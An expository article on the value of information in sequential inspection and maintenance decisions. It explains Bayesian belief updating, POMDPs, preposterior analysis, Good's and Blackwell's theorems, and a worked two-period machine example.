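# The value of information in sequential inspection decisions, and how it is approximated

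## Inspecting and acting when the true condition is hidden

A sequential inspection decision arises when someone must choose repeatedly whether to pay to inspect something in their care whose condition they cannot see. An engineer cannot see a fatigue crack inside a weld on a steel bridge, and a doctor cannot see an early tumour. Either can order a test, but the test costs money and is sometimes wrong, and its result will be out of date in a year or two because cracks and tumours grow.

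The value of information is, roughly, the expected cost that a measurement saves by changing later decisions. Decision analysts, operations researchers, structural engineers and computer scientists have studied how to calculate it for problems of this kind, and most of them now use the same mathematical model. The model began in the quality control of production lines, where Girshick and Rubin published an early version in 1952. The decision-maker in the model is usually called the agent, and may be a person, a firm or a program.

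### A machine that is sound or damaged

The smallest useful case is a machine with two possible conditions, sound or damaged. At the start of each period, the agent can run the machine as it is, repair it, or pay for an inspection before deciding between the two. Running a damaged machine is expensive because it makes bad parts or may break down, while repairing a sound one wastes the cost of the repair. *Quality Control Under Markovian Deterioration* (Ross, 1968) analyses nearly this problem for a production line, and *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Monahan, 1982) uses a general two-state version to compare the many maintenance models that had appeared by then. Two states can be enough for real data too. *Structural Estimation of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2020) applies a good-or-bad model to the replacement of bus engines, where mileage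 and specialised tests give only signals of the engine's condition.

The machine's true condition is its state. The agent cannot see the state, so it holds a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state given everything observed and done so far. With two states, the belief is just the probability $p$ that the machine is damaged. An action is a choice that affects the state or the costs, here keeping the machine running or repairing it. An inspection is a paid measurement that changes the belief but not the state.

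Two probabilities describe how good an inspection is. The detection probability $d$ is the chance of an alarm when the machine is damaged, and the false-alarm probability $f$ is the chance of an alarm when it is sound. Ross assumed perfect inspections, with $d=1$ and $f=0$. Real structural inspections are less accurate, and their accuracy depends on the size of the damage. *Optimal Inspection and Maintenance Planning for Deteriorating Structural Components* (Morato, Papakonstantinou and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual way to model this, a probability-of-detection curve such as $F_0\,(1-e^{-x/\lambda})$, where $x$ is the damage size and engineers estimate $F_0$ and $\lambda$ from experiments. On this curve, a small crack is easy to miss, and even a very large one goes undetected with probability $1-F_0$. The two-state machine has only one damaged state, so the single number $d$ replaces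 the curve.

The agent also needs a planning horizon, which is the number of periods over which it adds up costs, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a cost by $\gamma$ for each period of delay. With $\gamma=0.95$, a cost of 100 due ten periods from now counts as about 60. Morato and colleagues interpret discounting as economists do, as converting future money into present value. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, also interpret it as a chance of $1-\gamma$ that the task ends after each period, which gives the same total. Discounting also keeps the total finite when the horizon is infinite. Bhustali, Morato and colleagues (2026), in *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*, chose an infinite horizon for their maintenance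 problems partly for convenience. Solvers built for infinite horizons can handle a fixed end date only if the modeller includes the current period in the state, which multiplies the number of states by the number of periods.

### What an inspection does to the belief

Bayes' rule gives the posterior, the belief after the agent has taken a result into account:

$$p_{\text{alarm}}=\frac{p\,d}{p\,d+(1-p)\,f},\qquad p_{\text{clear}}=\frac{p\,(1-d)}{p\,(1-d)+(1-p)(1-f)}.$$

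Suppose the chance of damage is 0.2, the detection probability 0.9 and the false-alarm probability 0.1. Of 1,000 such machines, about 200 are damaged, and 180 of those set off an alarm. Another 80 alarms come from the 800 sound machines, for a total of 260. An alarm therefore raises the belief that a machine is damaged from 0.2 to 180/260, or about 0.69. Of the 740 machines with a clear result, 20 are damaged, so a clear result lowers the belief to about 0.027.

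Although the test is right nine times in ten, nearly a third of all alarms are false because sound machines outnumber damaged ones four to one. The posterior probability of damage after an alarm is therefore lower than the test's accuracy.

If we weight the two posteriors by how often they occur, we get $0.26\times0.692+0.74\times0.027=0.2$, the belief we started with. This average always equals the starting belief, so before an inspection the agent can expect its belief to change, but not to rise or fall on average. The inspection is therefore useful only if the agent would act differently at 0.69 than at 0.027.

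Each further result updates the belief in the same way. If a second inspection of the same machine also gives an alarm, the belief rises to about 0.95. If it comes back clear, the belief returns to exactly 0.2, because at these error rates an alarm and a clear result are equally strong evidence in opposite directions. This calculation assumes that the two inspections err independently given the true state. If some harmless feature of the machine causes a false alarm every time, a second alarm adds much less evidence.

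### How the belief drifts between inspections

Machines deteriorate whether or not anyone looks at them. Let $q$ be the chance that a sound machine becomes damaged during a period, and suppose that damage stays until someone repairs it. An agent that runs the machine on and observes nothing must then raise its belief from $p$ to

$$p+(1-p)\,q,$$

and Ross shows that after $n$ such periods the belief is $1-(1-p)(1-q)^n$. The formula is simply the chance that the machine was not sound to begin with or has failed to stay sound since.

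With $q=0.05$, the belief climbs from 0.027 after the clear result above to 0.08, 0.12, 0.17 and then 0.21 over the next four months, when it is slightly higher than it was before the inspection. The faster the deterioration, the sooner a clear result goes out of date. If the agent neither inspects nor repairs, the belief eventually approaches 1.

*Maintenance optimization of a two-component system with mixed observability* (Zhang, Castro and Gamiz, 2026) studies pairs of components such as a motor and a gear. Sensors show the motor's condition exactly, but the gear gives only indirect signs of wear, like vibration and noise. An overheating motor wears the gear faster, so how quickly the agent's belief about the gear changes depends on what the sensors show about the motor.

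A repair changes the agent's belief as well as the machine. After a perfect repair the machine is sound, and by the start of the next period the chance of damage is $q$, whatever it was before. The agent can therefore remove its doubt without inspecting, by paying for a repair that may be unnecessary.

### The general model

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, extends the same structure to any number of states, actions and inspections. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the present state and action and on nothing earlier. "Partially observable" means that the agent gets results that are only probabilistically related to the state. In the form that suits inspection problems, a POMDP consists of:

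- a set $S$ of states and a starting belief $b_0$ over them;
- a set $A$ of actions, with $T(s'\mid s,a)$ the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
- a set $E$ of inspections, one of which is "do not inspect", with $Z(o\mid s,e)$ the probability that inspection $e$ gives result $o$ in state $s$;
- a cost $C(s,a)$ for each state and action, and a price $k(e)$ for each inspection;
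- a discount factor $\gamma$ and a planning period of $N$ periods, where $N$ may be infinite.

For the machine, $T$ holds the deterioration probability $q$ and the effect of a repair, and $Z$ holds $d$ and $f$. Once the agent has inspected, acted and let the period pass, its belief changes in two steps:

$$b^{o}(s)=\frac{Z(o\mid s,e)\,b(s)}{\sum_{r\in S}Z(o\mid r,e)\,b(r)},\qquad b'(s')=\sum_{s\in S}T(s'\mid s,a)\,b^{o}(s).$$

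The first step is Bayes' rule and the second is drift. A policy is a rule that says, for each belief, whether to inspect and which action to take. One policy for the machine would be to run on below a belief of 0.1, inspect between 0.1 and 0.6, and repair above that. An optimal policy is one that minimises the expected total cost

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^{t}\bigl(k(e_t)+C(s_t,a_t)\bigr)\right],$$

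and the lowest total that any policy can reach from a given belief is the value function at that belief. Much of the literature, including Kaelbling and colleagues, maximises rewards instead. A reward is a cost with its sign reversed, so their results carry over once every maximum becomes a minimum.

A general POMDP does not separate actions from inspections. Kaelbling and colleagues count this as a strength, since almost anything an agent does can both change the state and provide information. For example, a robot that drives forward and crashes has changed its position and learned that the corridor is a dead end. Maintenance problems usually allow a cleaner split. Andriotis, Papakonstantinou and Chatzi (2019), in *Value of structural health information in partially observable stochastic environments*, let only maintenance actions affect the transition probabilities, so observing changes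 only the agent's belief. The structural inspection benchmark in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) makes the same assumption about its tests. This split lets the modeller compare cases with and without an inspection while the machine behaves identically in both. The split fails when a test is destructive or when opening a sealed housing lets in dirt, and the modeller then has to let $T$ depend on the inspection too.

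### Why the belief is enough

After five years of monthly inspections, the agent has a long record of results and repairs, but it can discard the record and keep only its current belief without loss. Future costs and results depend on the present state and the agent's later actions. The past matters only for what it reveals about the present state, and the belief already contains that information. Two agents with different records but the same belief therefore face the same probabilities of every future cost under every plan, so a plan that is best for one is best for the other. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic. Monahan credits Striebel with proving the result for a wide class of control problems. It lets us treat a problem with a hidden state as one with an observed state, namely the belief.

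Cruder summaries lose information that matters to the decision. Kaelbling and colleagues reject keeping only the most probable state, because an agent needs to account for how unsure it is. A machine is more likely sound than damaged whether its probability of damage is 0.027 or 0.45, but an inspection could easily be worth its price at 0.45 and a waste at 0.027. Keeping only the most recent result is also inadequate, because an alarm is much weaker evidence of damage on a machine that someone repaired last month than on one that has run for years.

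A POMDP assumes that the agent knows the transition and result probabilities. Monahan uses this assumption to separate POMDPs from the literature on control with unknown parameters. In practice, engineers often do not know how fast a particular component deteriorates. The standard solution is to make the unknown rate part of the hidden state, so that the belief covers both the rate and the damage. Morato and colleagues do this for fatigue cracks, in answer to claims in the literature that POMDPs could not handle such cases. This makes the state space larger. With 30 levels of damage and 10 possible rates, the belief has to cover 300 combinations.

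### The order of events within a period

From here on, the agent may inspect at the start of each period. It then acts, knowing the result of any inspection, and then the state may change. An alarm on Monday morning can therefore lead to a repair that afternoon. The maintenance model in *An investigation of belief-free DRL and MCTS for inspection and maintenance planning* (2023) uses the same order. The agent first receives a noisy measurement of the deterioration, then takes an action that affects the deterioration level in the next period.

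In many papers, including those of Andriotis and colleagues and Kaelbling and colleagues, the agent acts, the state changes, and the agent then observes a result. In *Act-Then-Measure*, by Krale, Simão and Jansen (2023), the agent chooses an action and a measurement together. The measurement reveals the state that the action led to, so it can inform the next action but not the one it was chosen with. Monahan treats observing first and observing last as equivalent, and for most purposes they are, since an inspection at the end of one period can also be the inspection at the start of the next. But an agent that observes last cannot inspect before its first action, and the cost of each inspection is counted one period later, which is why Andriotis and colleagues multiply that cost by the discount factor.

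A more important difference is that the agent in Ross's model must choose between producing, inspecting and repairing in each period, so if an inspection finds the line in the bad state, repair cannot start until the next period. Ross's inspection cost also includes the cost of producing the inspected item. Numbers from that model therefore do not carry over directly to a model that allows inspection and repair in the same period.

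### Observations that arrive free

Some information is free, such as the fact that a beam has collapsed or an engine has stopped. Andriotis and colleagues use the term default observations for signals that the agent receives whatever it chooses to do, and their main example is failure or near-failure. Bhustali and colleagues note that the free signal may be as simple as whether the system still functions. It may also be a continuous but noisy reading, as in *A Markov Quality Control Process Subject to Partial Observation*, where imperfect observations of the process arrive during ordinary production as well as during inspection.

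A month without a breakdown is also evidence about the machine's condition. Suppose a damaged machine breaks down visibly with probability 0.3 in a month and a sound one never does. If the agent puts the probability of damage at 0.2 and sees no breakdown that month, Bayes' rule lowers it to $0.14/0.94$, or about 0.15, before we add the month's drift. An agent that ignored this evidence would overestimate the chance of damage and probably inspect too often. The value of a paid inspection depends on what the agent would learn without it, so a model that leaves out the free signals will tend to overstate that value.

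Costs can reveal the machine's condition in the same way. Ross explicitly assumes that the agent does not directly learn the extra cost of producing in the bad state, because otherwise the agent could infer the state from that cost and would not need to inspect. If the agent sees a monthly bill that depends on the machine's condition, the model should include the bill as another free observation.

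## The value of one measurement before one action

Suppose the agent chooses only once whether to run the machine or repair it, and may inspect it first. The value of the inspection is the lowest expected cost under the agent's current belief, minus the average, over the possible results, of the lowest expected cost under the posterior that each result produces.

In the notation of the general model, the lowest expected cost of acting on a belief $b$ is

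$$L(b)=\min_{a\in A}\sum_{s\in S} b(s)\,C(s,a),$$

and the value of inspection $e$ is

$$\mathrm{VoI}(b,e)=L(b)-\sum_{o}\Pr(o\mid b,e)\,L(b^{o}),\qquad \Pr(o\mid b,e)=\sum_{s\in S}Z(o\mid s,e)\,b(s).$$

This value does not include the inspection's price $k(e)$. Subtracting the price gives the net value of information, and the inspection is worth buying if that is positive. In *Value of Information Analysis with Structural Reliability Methods*, Straub (2013) defines the value in the same way for bridges and other structures, assuming that every consequence can be priced in money and that the owner cares only about expected cost. A risk-averse owner would have to replace costs with utilities, and the most they should pay for an inspection would then no longer be the difference between two expected costs.

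### Preposterior analysis

The agent has to value the inspection before it knows the result, so it must work out in advance what it would believe and do after each possible result, a method called preposterior analysis. Both the method and the concept of the value of information go back to Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer's 1961 book *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, as Konakli and Faber acknowledge in *Value of Information Analysis in Structural Safety* (2014). Ronald Howard developed the idea for decision analysis in his 1966 paper *Information Value Theory*, arguing that nobody can sensibly budget for experiments without first putting a price on the uncertainty they would reduce.

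For the machine, let a failure cost 100 and a repair 30, and let the chance of damage be 0.2. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that a damaged machine always fails if the agent runs it and that a repaired one never does. Without an inspection, running the machine has an expected cost of $0.2\times100=20$, which is less than 30, so the agent runs it. The inspection is the one from the previous section, with a detection probability of 0.9 and a false-alarm probability of 0.1. The analysis has six steps:

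1. List the possible results, here an alarm and a clear result.
2. Find the probability of each. An alarm has probability 0.26 and a clear result 0.74.
3. Update the belief for each. The chance of damage becomes 0.692 after an alarm and 0.027 after a clear result.
4. Choose the best action again for each. After an alarm, running would cost 69.2 on average, so the agent repairs for 30. After a clear result, running costs only 2.7 on average, so the agent runs the machine.
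5. Average the lowest costs: $0.26\times30+0.74\times2.7=9.8$.
6. Subtract this from the cost of acting blind: $20-9.8=10.2$.

The agent should therefore pay anything up to 10.2 for this inspection.

Counting the outcomes for 1,000 machines gives the same number. The inspection catches 180 of the 200 damaged machines, and each catch replaces a failure costing 100 with a repair costing 30, which saves 12,600 in total. It also causes 80 needless repairs of sound machines, which cost 2,400. The net saving is 10,200, or 10.2 per machine. The value of information is an expected saving, so a worthwhile inspection can still lose money in individual cases, as it does for the owners of those 80 sound machines even if the inspection is free.

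### Perfect information as an upper bound

A perfect inspection would identify exactly the 200 damaged machines. The agent would repair those and run the rest, at an average cost of $0.2\times30=6$. Perfect information is therefore worth $20-6=14$. The real inspection is worth 3.8 less, with 1.4 lost to the 20 damaged machines it misses and 2.4 to the 80 false alarms. Raiffa and Schlaifer call the value of an imperfect measurement, here 10.2, the value of sample information.

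In general, the value of perfect information is

$$\mathrm{VoPI}(b)=L(b)-\sum_{s\in S}b(s)\,\min_{a\in A}C(s,a).$$

No inspection can be worth more than learning the state exactly. An agent that is still unsure of the state after an inspection must choose one action for all the states that remain possible, so on average it cannot do better than an agent that knows the state and picks the best action for it.

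The bound is easy to compute because it depends only on the agent's present belief and the table of costs. The agent does not have to know the inspection's error rates, apply Bayes' rule or average over results, the step that takes the most computation when a measurement can take any value on a continuous scale. If a contractor offers to inspect the machine for 15, the agent can refuse without knowing how accurate the equipment is. An offer at 12 passes this check, so the agent needs the full calculation, which shows that the 0.9/0.1 inspection is not worth 12 either.

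How much the bound rules out depends on the problem. Straub gives the example of a steel component with a chance of about 0.7% of failing from fatigue within 20 years. Failure costs between 360,000 and 1.6 million depending on when it happens, and replacement costs between 16,000 and 80,000. Without measurements, the best plan is never to replace the component, which has an expected cost of about 3,620. Perfect information is worth 3,450, or 95% of that expected cost. Failures are rare and replacement is much cheaper than failure, so an agent that knew which components would fail could avoid almost all of the expected cost. A bound this high rules out only very expensive monitoring systems.

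No crack measurement could reach this bound, because perfect information in Straub's sense means knowing whether and when the component will fail. As he points out, even exact knowledge of the material would leave the future loads uncertain. Assuming perfect knowledge of only the quantity that the inspection measures gives a tighter bound. Konakli and Faber calculate this bound for a component whose strength an inspection reveals exactly while the load on it stays unknown. The value of a noisy strength measurement approached that of the exact one as the measurement error shrank, and approached zero as the error grew. The tighter bound takes more work to calculate, because it involves choosing the best action for every possible strength and then averaging, which they did with 10,000 simulated strengths.

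### A result has value only if it changes the action

In the machine example, all of the inspection's value comes from the alarm. After a clear result, the agent runs the machine as it would have without the inspection, so it saves nothing. After an alarm, the agent repairs the machine instead, which lowers its expected cost from 69.2 to 30. Multiplying this saving of 39.2 by the 0.26 chance of an alarm gives an expected saving of 10.2, as before.

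If the cost of a repair rises to 80, the agent should repair only if the chance of damage is above 0.8. An alarm still raises its belief from 0.2 to 0.69, which is no longer enough to justify a repair. The agent runs the machine whatever the result, so the inspection is worth nothing, even though its accuracy and its effect on the belief are unchanged. Perfect information would still be worth 4, since in one case out of five it would replace a failure costing 100 with a repair costing 80.

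The starting belief matters in the same way. With the repair price back at 30, the agent is indifferent between running and repairing when its belief that the machine is damaged is 0.3. The inspection has a positive value only for starting beliefs between about 0.045 and 0.79. Below that range the agent would run the machine even after an alarm, and above it the agent would repair even after a clear result. The value is highest, at 16.8, when the belief is 0.3. It is only 10 at a belief of 0.5, where the agent is most unsure whether the machine is damaged. The inspection is therefore worth most where the agent is indifferent between actions, which need not be where it is most uncertain about the state. This difference will matter for methods that score measurements by information gain.

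Konakli and Faber found something similar in their structural component, which had a 30-year service life. When they increased the uncertainty about its strength while holding its initial probability of failure constant, the value of measuring the strength did not rise steadily, although it rose almost steadily as a share of the expected cost without a measurement.

The value of an inspection also depends on which actions are available to the agent. Straub notes that an action can be best under uncertainty without being best in any known state. Suppose the agent can run the machine at half speed, at a cost of 10 if the machine is sound and 40 if it is damaged. An agent that knew the state would never choose this, because running a sound machine at full speed costs nothing and repairing a damaged one costs 30. But when the probability of damage is 0.2, half speed has an expected cost of 16,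 compared with 20 for the best of the other actions. The agent still repairs after an alarm and runs at full speed after a clear result, so the expected cost with an inspection stays at 9.8, and the value of the inspection falls from 10.2 to 6.2. An analyst who leaves out a good compromise action like this will overvalue information.

A measurement can consist of several readings. If the agent takes two readings with independent errors before acting, it should repair the machine only if both give an alarm, since one alarm and one clear result leave the belief at 0.2. The expected cost is then 8.9, so the pair is worth 11.1. The second reading adds just 0.9 of this because it changes the action only when it comes back clear after an alarm.

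A single decision can also depend on readings of several parts. Konakli and Faber analysed a system of three similar components that the owner must either replace together or leave alone. Inspecting one or two of them was worth the price only when their strengths were highly correlated, so that measuring one gave good evidence about the others. In that case it was best to inspect one if the components worked in parallel and two if they worked in series.

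### Why the value cannot be negative

An agent that gets a free result can ignore it and do what it would have done anyway. It switches to another action only when that action has a lower expected cost given the result. So on average, a free result cannot raise the expected cost of an agent that updates correctly and chooses optimally.

A table makes the argument exact. For the machine, multiply the expected cost of each action after each result by the probability of that result:

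| | Alarm | Clear | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Run | 18.0 | 2.0 | 20.0 |
| Repair | 7.8 | 22.2 | 30.0 |

Without an inspection, the agent has to pick one row and pay both of its entries, so the best it can do is 20. With an inspection, it can pick a different row in each column, and it pays $7.8+2.0=9.8$. The sum of the smallest entries in each column can never exceed the total of any single row. Writing $g(o,a)=\sum_s b(s)\,Z(o\mid s,e)\,C(s,a)$ for the entries, we have for any number of actions and results

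$$\sum_o \min_a g(o,a)\;\le\;\min_a\sum_o g(o,a).$$

The left side is the expected cost with the inspection and the right side is the expected cost without it. The two are equal only if the same action is best after every possible result.

The statistician I. J. Good published this proof in 1967 in a three-page note, *On the Principle of Total Evidence*. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) explains that Good was answering a puzzle posed by the philosopher A. J. Ayer. The probability that a horse wins may be 0.3 given one body of evidence and 0.5 given a larger one. Each figure is correct relative to its evidence, so the puzzle is why a gambler should prefer the second. Good answered that acting on more evidence has at least as high an expected utility, provided the evidence is free. He maximised utility, so his inequality has maxima in place of minima and points the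 other way. He also applied the argument to evidence the agent already has, treating a look through one's own records as a free observation.

The idea is older than Good's note. Frank Ramsey sketched a version in two unpublished pages in the 1920s, and Torsell finds a closely related argument about repeated bets in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. Leonard Savage proved a form of the theorem in 1954, and Good acknowledged Raiffa and Schlaifer's treatment.

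The proof rests on several assumptions, most of which Skyrms sets out in *The Value of Knowledge*. The agent must be certain that it will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best action. The measurement must not change the state or the available actions, which rules out testing whether a match is dry by lighting it. The agent must also evaluate actions as Savage did, using state probabilities that do not depend on the action it chooses. Skyrms shows that the theorem fails in Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, where choosing an action can be evidence about the state. Finally, the agent must start with definite probabilities. Eichberger and Pasichnichenko (2025) find that the value of information can be negative for some agents without them. For an engineer, the assumption most likely to fail is that the measurement does not change the state.

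### Why the expected cost falls when the average belief does not

An inspection can lower the expected cost even though it leaves the machine's expected chance of damage at 0.2, because the lowest expected cost does not change in proportion to the belief.

For the machine, $L(p)=\min(100p,\,30)$, which rises in a straight line from 0 to 30, has a kink at $p=0.3$ and is flat after that. This function is concave, meaning that a straight line joining any two points on its graph never lies above the graph. $L$ is concave in every problem of this kind, because the expected cost of each action is linear in the belief and $L$ is the minimum of these linear functions.

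The inspection moves the agent's probability from 0.2 to either 0.027, where the lowest cost is 2.7, or 0.692, where it is 30. The straight line between those two points on the graph has a height of 9.8 at 0.2, which is the expected cost with the inspection. The graph's height there is 20, so the value of the inspection is 10.2. For perfect information, the two points are at 0 and 1, the line has a height of 6 at 0.2, and the value is 14. If both posteriors lie on the same side of the kink, the line coincides with the graph and the inspection has no value, as happened when the repair price rose to 80 and moved the kink to 0.8.

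The general result is Jensen's inequality, which states that the average of a concave function's values is at most the function's value at the average. Skyrms works with utilities, so he uses the equivalent inequality for convex functions to reduce Good's theorem to its essentials. The agent only has to regard the coming change in its belief as genuine learning, meaning that if it knew what its later belief would be, it would adopt that belief now. Its expected later belief then equals its present one, and the theorem follows from Jensen's inequality. The agent need not be able to describe the results in advance, or even know what kind of experience will change its mind.

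### Comparing one inspection with another

The value of an inspection depends on the costs and the starting belief, so an agent choosing between two inspections normally has to calculate both values. But sometimes one inspection is at least as good as the other for every agent. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) studies when this happens, using a definition due to Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman. Any rule for choosing actions from results produces a list of expected losses, one for each state. One experiment is more informative than another if, in every decision problem, every such list attainable with the second is also attainable with the first.

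Nobody can check every decision problem, but one inspection is at least as valuable as another in all of them if adding random errors to its results produces results equivalent to the other's. The errors may depend on the original result but not on the true state. Suppose a clerk copies out the results of the 0.9/0.1 inspection and writes down the wrong one a tenth of the time, at random. The clerk's reports are equivalent to a worse inspection, with a detection probability of 0.82 and a false-alarm probability of 0.18, and at the original costs they are worth 7.2 instead of 10.2. No agent could prefer the clerk's reports to the originals, since anyone with the originals could produce equivalent reports by adding the same errors. In Blackwell's terms, the original inspection is sufficient for the clerk's version, which economists now call a garbling of the original.

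Blackwell proved that an experiment that is sufficient for another is always more informative, but he proved the converse only for problems with two states. Blackwell (1953) settled the general case in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, crediting Sherman and Stein with the case of finitely many results. An inspection is therefore at least as valuable as another for all costs and all starting beliefs exactly when the other is a garbling of it, meaning that adding random errors to the first inspection's results can reproduce the second's. A perfect inspection ranks above every other because adding errors to the truth can reproduce any inspection. An inspection whose results are unrelated to the state ranks below every other and has zero value. The ordering therefore implies that no inspection is worth more than perfect information or less than zero.

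QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* describes the same ranking in terms of the posteriors, which a more informative experiment spreads more widely around the same average. Because $L$ is concave, a wider spread means a lower expected cost. Blackwell also showed that if one inspection is sufficient for another, then any number of independent readings from the first is sufficient for the same number from the second.

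The theorem relies on Good's assumptions about how the agent updates and chooses, and it does not account for prices. A perfect inspection of the machine has a net value of 5 at a price of 9. The 0.9/0.1 inspection is the better purchase at a price of 5, because its net value is 5.2.

Many pairs of inspections also have no fixed ranking. For example, neither the 0.9/0.1 inspection nor one that never gives a false alarm but detects only 60% of damage is a garbling of the other. Adding errors to the first cannot remove its false alarms without removing every alarm, and adding random alarms to the second until its false-alarm probability is 0.1 raises its detection probability only to 0.64. With repairs at 30, the first inspection is worth 10.2 and the second 8.4. With repairs at 80, the first is worth nothing and the second is worth 2.4, because its alarms always indicate real damage and so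 justify even the expensive repair. Since the better inspection depends on the price of a repair, the agent has to do the preposterior analysis for both.

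## The value of an inspection when more decisions follow

So far the agent has acted once and then incurred no further costs. A real machine keeps running, so an agent that finds damage today also avoids some of next month's losses, and it may be able to inspect again before then. The expected costs with and without an inspection must therefore both include future costs.

### The recursion

Two functions describe each period. $V_n(b)$ is the value function when $n$ periods are left and the agent has not yet decided whether to inspect. $U_n(b)$ is the lowest expected cost once inspecting is over for the period and the agent only has to act on the belief $b$. If $b_a$ is the belief that $b$ drifts to after action $a$, then

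$$U_n(b)=\min_{a\in A}\Bigl[\sum_{s\in S}b(s)\,C(s,a)+\gamma V_{n-1}(b_a)\Bigr],$$

$$V_n(b)=\min_{e\in E}\Bigl[k(e)+\sum_o \Pr(o\mid b,e)\,U_n(b^o)\Bigr],$$

with $V_0=0$. In the first equation the agent picks the action with the lowest sum of immediate cost and discounted future cost. In the second it picks an inspection, knowing that it will act on the result. One of the options in $E$ is not to inspect, which costs nothing and leaves the belief at $b$, so $V_n(b)$ is never higher than $U_n(b)$. If free observations arrive between periods, $V_{n-1}(b_a)$ becomes an average over the beliefs they lead to.

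In *Value of Information Analysis in Non-stationary Stochastic Decision Environments*, Song, Zhang and colleagues also divide each period into an inspection sub-step and a maintenance sub-step. They credit this division to Memarzadeh and Pozzi's *Value of information in sequential decision making* (2016).

The step value of information is the value of one inspection made now, with all later decisions taken into account:

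$$\mathrm{VoI}_n(b,e)=U_n(b)-\sum_o\Pr(o\mid b,e)\,U_n(b^o).$$

The agent should inspect when this value exceeds the price $k(e)$. The formula is the same as the one for a single action, except that $U_n$ replaces $L$. In the last period the two formulas are identical because $U_1=L$.

With more than one period left, $U_n$ is much harder to calculate than $L$, which depends only on the belief and the table of costs. $U_n$ at a single belief depends on $V_{n-1}$ at the next belief, which depends on $U_{n-1}$ at the posterior after every result of every inspection the agent might then buy, and so on until the final period. To value today's inspection, the agent has to work out, for each result it might get, what it would inspect next month, what it would believe after each result of that inspection, and what it would then do.

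Subtracting the price from the step value gives the net step value, and the second equation of the recursion can then take the form

$$V_n(b)=U_n(b)-\max_{e\in E}\bigl[\mathrm{VoI}_n(b,e)-k(e)\bigr].$$

Andriotis and colleagues derive a version of this from the Bellman equation, a recursion that defines a value function in terms of its own later values. In their model the agent acts before it observes, so they find the inspection with the largest net value for each maintenance action and then choose the best action. Andriotis and Papakonstantinou (2020), in *Deep reinforcement learning driven inspection and maintenance planning under incomplete information*, write the same equation in terms of costs. An agent with an optimal POMDP policy therefore does not need a separate value-of-information analysis to schedule its inspections, because the policy already picks the inspection with the largest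 net value in every period.

### Two periods, worked through

Suppose the agent looks after the machine for two periods, without discounting. Running a damaged machine costs 40 per period, and running a sound one costs nothing. A repair costs 30 and takes effect immediately. The machine has a 0.2 chance of being damaged at the start. A sound machine has a 0.2 chance of becoming damaged between the periods, and damage stays until the agent repairs it. A perfect inspection costs 3.

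The calculation starts with period two and works backwards. If the chance of damage in that period is $p$, running the machine costs $40p$ on average and repairing it costs 30. Inspecting first costs $3+30p$ on average, because the agent repairs only if it finds damage. The agent should therefore run the machine without inspecting when $p$ is below 0.3, inspect when $p$ is between 0.3 and 0.9, and repair without inspecting when $p$ is above 0.9.

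In period one, an agent that does not inspect should run the machine, at an expected cost of 8. By period two the chance of damage has risen to $0.2+0.8\times0.2=0.36$. Running the machine again has an expected cost of 14.4, so the expected total is 22.4 if the agent never inspects.

An agent that inspects in period one finds a sound machine with probability 0.8. In that case it runs the machine at no cost, starts period two with a belief of 0.2 that the machine is damaged, and runs it again at an expected cost of 8. With probability 0.2 the agent finds damage and repairs it for 30. The repaired machine also has a 0.2 chance of damage by period two, which adds an expected cost of 8 and brings the total to 38. The expected cost over both periods is therefore $0.8\times8+0.2\times38=14$, excluding the price of the inspection.

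What the inspection is worth depends on what the agent assumes about period two:

| What happens after period one | Cost without the first inspection | Cost with it, before its price | Value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing that matters | 8.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| A second period, no second inspection | 22.4 | 14.0 | 8.4 |
| A second period, second inspection costs 3 | 21.8 | 14.0 | 7.8 |
| A second period, second inspection free | 18.8 | 12.0 | 6.8 |

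Of 1,000 machines, 200 are damaged at the start. Repairing a damaged machine instead of running it saves 10 in period one and 32 in period two, when its expected cost is 8 instead of 40. The inspection is therefore worth 2 per machine if only period one counts and 8.4 if both periods count, with more than three quarters of the value coming from period two. An agent that ignored period two would refuse to pay 3 for the inspection. A one-step rule would use the value of 8.4, which is calculated as if no inspection follows.

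The first inspection's value falls to 7.8 when a second is available, because an agent that skipped the first can partly make up for it. At a belief of 0.36, that agent would buy the second inspection, lowering its expected cost in period two from 14.4 to 13.8. An agent that bought the first inspection starts period two with a belief of 0.2 whatever the result was, and at that belief a second inspection is worth only 2. The second inspection therefore helps only the agent that skipped the first, which reduces the first inspection's value by 0.6. Song and colleagues warn that, in practice, an analysis with a single decision based only on current information can likewise overestimate the value of information.

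Li and Pozzi (2021), in *Information Avoidance and Overvaluation in Sequential Decision Making under Epistemic Constraints*, call the value of an inspection "pessimistic" if no further inspections will be available and "optimistic" if they will always be available for free. For this machine the pessimistic value is 8.4 and the optimistic value is 6.8, so today's inspection is worth less when later ones are free. Memarzadeh and Pozzi studied cases in between, in which later information arrives with a given probability in each period or can be bought.

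The best plan is to inspect in period one, repair if the machine is damaged, and run it without inspecting in period two. This costs 17.0, including the price of the inspection. Inspecting only in period two costs 21.8, and inspecting in both periods costs 18.0.

The second period also changes when the agent should inspect. With one period left, it should inspect only if the chance of damage is at least 0.3. With two left, this threshold falls to about 0.07, because damage that the agent misses now will cost it twice. If the agent does not inspect, the chance of damage above which it should repair also falls, from 0.75 to about 0.45.

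### The value of having inspections at all

The step value tells the agent whether to inspect today. An owner deciding whether to set up an inspection programme, or to buy a monitoring system, needs the life-cycle value of information, which is the saving over the whole planning period from having inspections available. Andriotis and colleagues define it by comparing two POMDPs with the same states, deterioration, maintenance actions and horizon. In the default problem the agent receives only free observations, and in the other it may also inspect. Written in costs, the life-cycle value is

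$$V^{\text{def}}(b)-V(b),$$

where $V^{\text{def}}$ is the value function of the default problem. $V$ normally includes what the agent pays for its inspections, so the difference is a net value. For the two-period machine it is $22.4-17.0=5.4$.

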